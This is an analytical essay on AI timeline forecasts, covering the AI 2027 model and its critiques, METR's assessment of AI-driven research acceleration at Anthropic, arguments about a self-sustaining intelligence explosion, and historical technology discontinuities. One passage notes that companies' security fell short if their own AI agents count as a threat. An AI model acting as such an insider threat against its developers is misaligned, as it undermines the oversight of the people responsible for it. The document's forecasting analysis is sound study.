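The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The team rejected most of the critique and said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. They agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence for such growth and relied on two conceptual arguments instead.

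One argument for faster-than-exponential growth, which METR had also made, starts from an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. METR measures tasks by how long people need to do them, so such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If companies ever build one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The argument is persuasive about the eventual shape of the curve, provided the AI's success rate stays above 80% on even the longest tasks, but it is little help in predicting when the acceleration begins. The team acknowledged that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though they thought this unlikely.

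Their other argument is that the skills needed to double task length change as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. An AI uses those skills over and over, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once. But titotal expected long tasks to be harder to learn because examples are scarce, and nobody has measurements at those lengths that could settle the question. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which shows that doublings can differ greatly in difficulty, but their finding comes from tasks much shorter than the ones in dispute.

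Someone who accepts both arguments still has to choose r. Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be without checking what the answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks implied an r of about 7%, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model reaches infinity in 64 months at 7% and in 15 months at 30%. Lifland did not consider this strong evidence and used about 8% in the next model.

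The team replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling. The answer is reasonable, but it also means that the curve has implications about the past that can be checked.

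A rough check against GPT-3, leaving out the research speed-up, gives a mixed result. METR put GPT-3's 80% horizon at about two seconds, roughly nine doublings below the 15 minutes used for April 2025. Traced back from that date, the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches two seconds in mid-2019, while a curve with a constant 4.5-month doubling time reaches it in late 2021. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so the first curve is closer. But a constant doubling time of about six and a half months would fit both GPT-3 and the April 2025 figure, and the team considers the two-second estimate almost meaningless.

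A bug largely caused the poor match with past data that titotal had found. The code was meant to increase only the part of the research multiplier above 1, but it increased the whole multiplier. Halfway through the rise from 1.1 to 8.5, it gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast nine months later and improved the superexponential curve's match with past data. The team called the good match largely luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

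The fix and the changes Lifland had made in May 2025, partly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The largest May change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These revisions came mainly from correcting and rebuilding the model, not from new measurements of AI. November 2029 is well inside the original range of October 2025 to 2039, but anyone who had relied on the 55% was badly misled.

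The team also apologized for a widely shared graph. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The curve did not come from the model, and a bug had given it the wrong shape. When OpenAI's newest models landed near this curve in 2025, Scott Alexander presented the results as support for the prediction. The team pointed out that the real model's central path was lower in 2025, so the same results would have been even further ahead of it. This is evidence that doublings were fast, but little evidence that each one takes less time than the last.

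### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions on the basis of a "shoddy toy model". A physicist would want strong theory or a successful test against data first, and this model had neither. titotal offered no alternative forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the substance of the critique but objected that it held AI forecasting to the standards of physics. He argued that no forecast that depends on human behaviour can meet those standards, and that people have to make decisions anyway. The AI Futures Project made the same argument with the example of someone considering law school. Enrolling is a bet that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming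 such AI is far away. The team wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

Mowshowitz conceded several of titotal's points, including that the model needed more uncertainty and that the nanosecond test had exposed something wrong with it. He thought the criticisms affected the date but did not change the basic picture. He also found it odd that Lifland and Jurkovic gave required horizons about a hundredfold apart in one method but agreed exactly on the lower horizon used in the other.

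The objection about physics is a fair response to the demand for strong validation, which nobody can supply yet, but it doesn't apply to the checks titotal ran. Comparing a model's implications with its authors' beliefs about the past requires no special precision, and here the comparison exposed a nine-month error. Mowshowitz described the exchange as peer review working as it should. One of his readers replied that most people had read *AI 2027* before the review took place.

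Lifland's record supports a modest version of the team's defence. In 2025 he distrusted his preferred model enough to move its median from December 2028 to 2030, and in August 2026 he judged that the later date looked more accurate. The model gave him something explicit to adjust, and others could find its mistakes, but the improvement in the forecast came from his intuition about unknown errors.

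### The successor model

At the end of 2025 the team released the AI Futures Model, which combined the two methods and dropped RE-Bench. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The horizon in this model depends on effective compute rather than directly on time, so slower growth in computing power makes the forecast date later.

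In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was METR's revised task set, on which recent doublings were faster. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering the horizon removes about one and a half doublings, or roughly six months, and that change comes from a judgement about what the horizon means rather than from the trend.

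By August the team had become less comfortable with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did, and disagreements about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions. Both points resemble titotal's criticisms.

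They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times as fast AI makes a company's programmers. If uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. This gives 21 months, or about May 2028. The table changes one number at a time:

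| Assumption | Months left |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 |

The two alternative values for present uplift come from measurements. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had made this too low. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The doubling time is even less certain. The AI Futures Project derived a figure of about 3.5 months from two Anthropic surveys, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five in deference to other researchers. An exponential fits any two points perfectly, so two surveys can't show that the trend is exponential. They also report different types of average, one the median answer among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the other a geometric mean.

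A reader also pointed out that no matter how much AI speeds up human programmers, this doesn't show that it could program without them, which is what the milestone requires.

The team also used revenue, estimating how much the leading AI company would earn once it had an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three feed into the same model of AI progress. The team acknowledged they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, although they had tried not to look at the results first.

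The August update shortened their timelines slightly. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. The forecasts were now explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not count against them. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on the forum GreaterWrong noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had not moved closer together over the years, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning". Because the two men share a model and a body of evidence, their disagreement shows how much the dates depend on judgement.

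### How the scenario's early predictions turned out

*AI 2027* made many concrete predictions for 2025 and 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July the figure was about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

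The story described early 2026 as a time of "Coding Automation", which the team considered very accurate. It put China's best models about six months behind the leading American ones, and the team estimated the real gap at about seven. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, and American companies had not reached the predicted level of security, at least if their own AI agents count as a threat. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI.

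Team members suggested that they had chosen a poor survey to measure attention, or should have left attention out, since people noticing AI doesn't make it develop faster. That would be a sensible reason to exclude it from a measure of technical progress, but dropping a category after it has failed also raises the grade. The August grading had already removed some older predictions, so faster progress does not explain all of the improvement from 65%.

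This is a good record for a detailed story written in April 2025. It shows that the team understood the direction of AI development and only moderately overestimated its speed. The record is much weaker evidence for an explosion in 2027, because the predictions graded so far cover a period when progress would look similar whether doubling times were shrinking or constant. Kokotajlo nevertheless used the pace so far as another way to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. At 75% of the scenario's speed, it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

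In August he still gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, the whole team had moved its forecast to 2027 because of a measurement at Anthropic (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

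## The measured speed-up at Anthropic and the forecasts built on it

The measurement that led the AI 2027 team to return its forecast to 2027 compares the slopes of two fitted lines. METR found that capability scores at Anthropic had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Such a ratio also matters for safety policy because Anthropic has promised to treat it as a warning sign.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety commitments, has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must plausibly be AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in computing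 power or other inputs. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

The size of a speed-up depends on which earlier rate is used as the baseline. Suppose scores rose by 16 points a year, slowed to 12 just before the change, and now rise by 28. The new rate is 2.3 times the 12-point rate but only 1.75 times the 16-point rate, so whether the rate of progress has doubled depends on the baseline. The policy uses the "fastest sustained rate", which is the stricter baseline.

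### A slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.28

The first estimates of the speed-up came in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic scored it on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared the slope of the scores before and after a break. The ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the date of the break.

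The ratio could vary this much because most of the evidence came from one model. The eight leading Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above their line. If the trend bent T years before Mythos Preview and then ran straight to it:

slope ratio = 1 + 5.8/(13.6 × T)

A bend six months earlier gives a ratio of 1.85, and a bend seven weeks earlier gives about 4.2. This simplified formula nearly reproduces Anthropic's whole range.

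The 5.8 points could equally be a one-time jump in level. They equal about five months of progress at the old rate, so Mythos Preview may have come about five months early without the trend getting steeper. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released afterwards, fits this explanation because it was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the measurement error. Faster research should have lifted the Opus models too, unless the gains took time to reach them.

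### What METR could see and what it could publish

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR worked from these records and did not ask to use the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date each internal model by the day most employees got access to it, so unreleased models could be compared with released ones on the same timeline.

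METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. The public benchmark analysis is only part of METR's case, and outsiders have to trust METR for the rest.

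METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. These measurements are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a company that reports only whether it is above or below 2 leaves out the most useful fact, which is how close it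 is to 2.

### About twice as fast, depending on the fit

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024. The other figures come from Brinsa and from Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Estimate | New slope ÷ old slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that fit | 1.5 to 2.8 |
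| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| Values that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. The last two matter more at the low end, where they give ratios of 1.1 and 1.4. A model's score on the index depends on the difficulty of the tasks it passes. If the newest tasks are harder than the analyst assumed, the newest models deserve higher scores and the recent slope is steeper, while easier tasks would make it shallower. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the fit which is right.

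The bottom row is a judgement that also draws on the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls it a confidence interval, which makes it sound like the output of a statistical procedure. Most of the METR team, though not all, settled on a factor of about 2.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press report METR's result in simpler terms, quoting its finding that Anthropic's benchmark gains over the latest year roughly equalled those of the previous two years combined. METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. It also warned that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the speed-up. A slow stretch before late 2025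 could have the same effect, as in the example with 12 and 16 points a year.

The warning about messy work is serious for anyone forecasting automated research. Naam also compared his data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google (see the section on time horizons) with the AI 2027 scenario. At 80% success, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. This comparison has the same problems as his others, but it concerns the kind of work an automated researcher would have to do.

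### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace. The 80% is a subjective estimate, not a figure fitted to data, and Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for it.

Anthropic's researchers did not agree on the cause. Some described how AI had changed their work. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, counted 11 researchers quoted in the assessment. Two mentioned hiring, one of them as the largest factor. A third favoured a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

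In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and had noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also objected in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this was happening.

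Code output gives an estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

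### A jump, a new slope or a late arrival

METR's chart is consistent with at least three explanations. The first is that Anthropic moved to larger models, which caused a jump in level. The second is that AI made research faster, which changed the slope. The third is that Anthropic adopted a training method OpenAI had already been using for a year.

The models the public has seen are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. Adding the latest internal models also raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

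A jump could still explain part of the rise. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to allow time for the new model to affect research, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay also suspects that some neighbouring points are versions of the same pretrained model, which would mean the chart has fewer independent observations than points.

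dprkay's fit gives Anthropic's recent smaller models, those outside the Mythos family, a slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may therefore be catching up by learning from the larger ones' output, which would make part of their speed temporary. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

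The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the third account in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI caused the 2024 trend break, which roughly doubled the slope of the frontier (the best score by any developer). OpenAI's models began improving faster and took the lead, while Anthropic's continued at their earlier pace. The slope for Anthropic's models then doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in public ECI scores. Each company thus doubled its pace once. If AI assistance had instead doubled the whole field's pace a second time, the frontier would now be moving at four times its original rate. Anthropic may have started using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

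The combined growth rate of a group of companies can rise when a faster-growing company overtakes the leader, even if each company's own growth rate stays the same. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

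METR's ratio of 1.4 with all developers' models is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic were partly catching up, but it could also mean that AI was speeding up research more at Anthropic than elsewhere. METR's account also allows for some catching up, since it says causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. The main disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later.

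If a new training method caused the speed-up, Anthropic's scores should follow a straight, steeper line until the method's gains run out. If AI is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as AI improves. The newest score does not settle which explanation is right. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. A reader replied that the new score was on trend, because the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have led to about 185 by mid-November.

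### Data that could separate the readings

Pretraining loss can help, because it measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning takes place. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The three accounts make different predictions:

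| Data | Jump from larger models | AI speeds up research | Late arrival of reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of later models of the same size | rise at the old rate | rise faster and faster | rise at a steady new rate |
| Pretraining loss | drops once, when size increases | falls faster if AI is improving pretraining | keeps its old pace |
| Reinforcement learning's share of compute in late 2025 | no special change | no special change | rises sharply |

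Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). One reader concluded from the chart that Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run, so any gap between their scores must come from later stages of training. To use the curve as a test, an analyst would also need to know the models' sizes and how much compute Anthropic spent on each stage. Even then, a faster fall in loss would not show whether AI or people had found the improvements. Anthropic could test that by having comparable research teams work with and without its newest models.

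OpenAI's loss data point to a change that the late-arrival account does not explain. OpenAI measured 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on held-out text from its own codebase, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI introduced reasoning training in 2024, so its arrival can't explain a break in 2026, and loss does not depend on reinforcement learning anyway.

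The ratio of 7.1 sounds more dramatic than it is, partly because the old slope was close to zero. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the data as showing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models became much more capable in that time. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and the chart may not fully correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but does not rule it out.

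Google DeepMind is another useful comparison, because it said in October 2026 that it used AI heavily but had not seen its progress accelerate. Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organizational investment.

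On 29 November, however, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI began to matter only in the weeks between them, or if it offset a slowdown in other sources of progress and so kept the index on a straight line. Either way, the amount of code AI writes is a poor proxy for the pace of AI progress, because it rose steeply at both companies while only one of them reported that progress had doubled.

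### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that a company must speed up its researchers by far more than a factor of 2 to double its overall progress. Only the starting point of this three-step argument is a measurement.

Capability depends on the compute used in training and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Call their growth rates c and a. If AI doubles the total, c + a, without changing c, the algorithms must supply the whole increase:

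required speed-up of algorithmic progress = (2(c + a) − c)/a = 2 + c/a

This figure is 3 if the two contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as algorithms. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Next, researchers need compute as well as time to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, with equal weights:

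research output = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If the compute for experiments stays on its old path, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times in research output requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The third step is that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Staff numbers still grow at about their old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to sustain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI now has to multiply the researchers' labour roughly tenfold, though she warns that the figure could be much higher or lower. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

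The table shows how much the result of the first two steps depends on the inputs, assuming that compute and algorithms contribute equally and that AI causes 80% of the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Labour needed, labour weight 0.7 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0-fold | 2.7-fold | 5.2-fold |
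| 2 | 1.8 | 3.9-fold | 6.8-fold | 24-fold |
| 3 | 2.6 | 7.8-fold | 18-fold | 120-fold |

Cotra noticed that her tenfold figure agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's Slack polls. The agreement adds little support, because her calculation can produce anything from 2 to 120 and METR considers the polls very loose evidence. The general point still holds, since even the lowest figure in the table is well above the 1.24 that the calculation started from. But the calculation estimates how much labour AI must be adding by assuming that METR is right about the pace and the cause, so it cannot confirm that METR is right.

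If researchers' speed keeps increasing as AI improves, the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The AI Futures Project's extrapolations

The AI Futures Project published its update five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They then used several simple methods and an adjusted version of their own model to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI.

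| Method | What the team extended | Main assumption | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing what to investigate, at the recent pace of progress | no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | exponential growth | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | no extra speed-up from automation | late 2027 |
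| Uplift per ECI point | the research speed gained from each point of capability | the gain keeps rising in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | a feedback loop in software | the loop sustains itself | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | simulations that match METR's estimate | the model's structure is sound | February 2027 |

Every row also requires judging what level of the series corresponds to an AI that can replace researchers, just as Bio Anchors required assuming an amount of compute. No company has yet had such an AI, so there is no data on what that level is.

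Forecasts also depend on the type of curve fitted to the data. In September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the February share was 1%, a straight line through both points reaches 90% in late November 2027, while a logistic curve through the same points, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches it around the end of January 2027. Because people still supervised the work that Claude led, a share of 90% would not necessarily mean that a company could do without them.

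The methods are less independent than they appear in the table. Several rely on Anthropic's data from the same year, including self-reports that the team thinks may be too optimistic, and two share a model of research taste. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was unusually fast for a temporary reason, most of the forecast dates are too early for that same reason.

The last row deserves separate attention because a result like METR's was very unlikely under the unfiltered model. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version, with Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Other forecasters were also surprised. Mowshowitz, who was not, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *METR Time Horizons* had forecast that research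 speed would double around early 2028.

To update the model, the team kept its equations and input ranges and discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026 made the dates later, because a model fitted only to the November estimate tends to produce faster growth than that.

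Filtering of this kind treats the measurement as correct, which is a strong assumption when the result was so unexpected. Suppose the model's 4% chance of a real speed-up this large was correct, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. After METR's report, the chance that the speed-up is real would be 25%. If the earlier model was wrong and the chance before the report had always been 30%, the chance after it would be 77%. Either way, the filtered model should not be the only guide. When fewer than one simulation in 25 passes the filter, those that do may have unusual inputs that compensate for a fault in the equations. The team looked for such faults and reached no strong conclusions.

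The team again assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its overall forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Its members also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts are subject to METR's uncertainty about the pace and the cause, as well as the team's own uncertainty about the level required.

### Earlier automation and a self-sustaining explosion

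Tom Davidson extended Bio Anchors in 2023 and now writes for the research organization Forethought. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's assessment. He treats it as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

An explosion requires a feedback loop that speeds up even when compute stays fixed. For example, if each step in capability makes research 1.5 times as productive but the next step 1.2 times as hard, each step takes 20% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many fit into 30 months. But if each step makes research only 1.1 times as productive, with the same increase in difficulty, each takes 9% longer than the last and progress slows down. AI could be doing most of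 the research in either case, so a high level of automation doesn't show which one applies.

Davidson divides the loop into three stages. In the first, more capable AI supplies more research labour. This stage looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because capability rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress and research labour appears to have grown enormously.

The second stage is that extra labour increases total research effort, even without extra compute for experiments. The pace of progress doubled while training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that labour is almost useless without more compute. This doesn't test the milder view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, or show what would happen if many of the best algorithms only work, or can only be discovered, at larger scales. METR foresaw no significant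 bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

In the third stage, more research effort produces more capable AI. If some of the recent progress came from research becoming easier, this stage is a little stronger than Davidson had believed. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should instead raise their estimate of this stage's strength, unless inputs such as hiring also grew faster. That argument is weaker if the late-arrival account is right, because a company can adopt reasoning training only once, so the resulting gains are poor evidence of how hard the next discoveries will be.

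Davidson concludes that it is still uncertain whether the loop would lead to an explosion, and is less convinced that it would than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Even without an explosion, fully automating AI research would make progress much faster than it is today.

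## How often technology trends break, and how wrong extrapolations have been

Most forecasts of an AI research explosion will take a year or more to resolve. Other technologies have much longer records, which can show how often progress has jumped or changed pace, and how far off simple extrapolations have been.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, some by offering a cash bounty. It investigated 38 trends, including bridge spans, book production and the strength of chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled, and did not count progress that only caught up after a long pause. It called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

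| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

One event can affect several trends, and only ten events caused the 14 jumps in the bottom row.

AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so 32% is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by reviewing 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably did not have jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big jump and assumed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50 and found jumps in three, all large and robust. That is consistent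 with Sempere's assumption of a third, but eight cases is a small sample, and Sempere's judgements relied mostly on Wikipedia articles.

Both studies estimate that a given trend has roughly a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in a given year, or about 1% in a decade. The modern rate may be higher, because most of the jumps AI Impacts found came after 1800, though better records could also explain that.

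### What caused the jumps

Several of the ten events happened when a technology crossed a threshold, as Grace explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of that decade. But no aeroplane could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919, when aeroplanes were about four times as fast as liners. Their speed had risen gradually, and the jump appeared only in the speed record for crossing the ocean. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957. Grace thinks a forecaster could have predicted it by watching the speed of rockets, because a missile has to fly extremely fast to reach another continent.

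Explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years before the first nuclear weapons, which were some 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. Possible causes of this jump include a newly discovered source of energy, the minimum mass of material a nuclear weapon needs to work at all, and development spending of about $23 billion in 2018 money. Other jumps reflected unusual priorities more than new technology. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. It was a poor weapon, with a small payload and little accuracy, and earlier engineers may have had no reason to build one.

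The study also includes the size of British warships, which grew along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The trend did not continue. About a decade earlier, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel had built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

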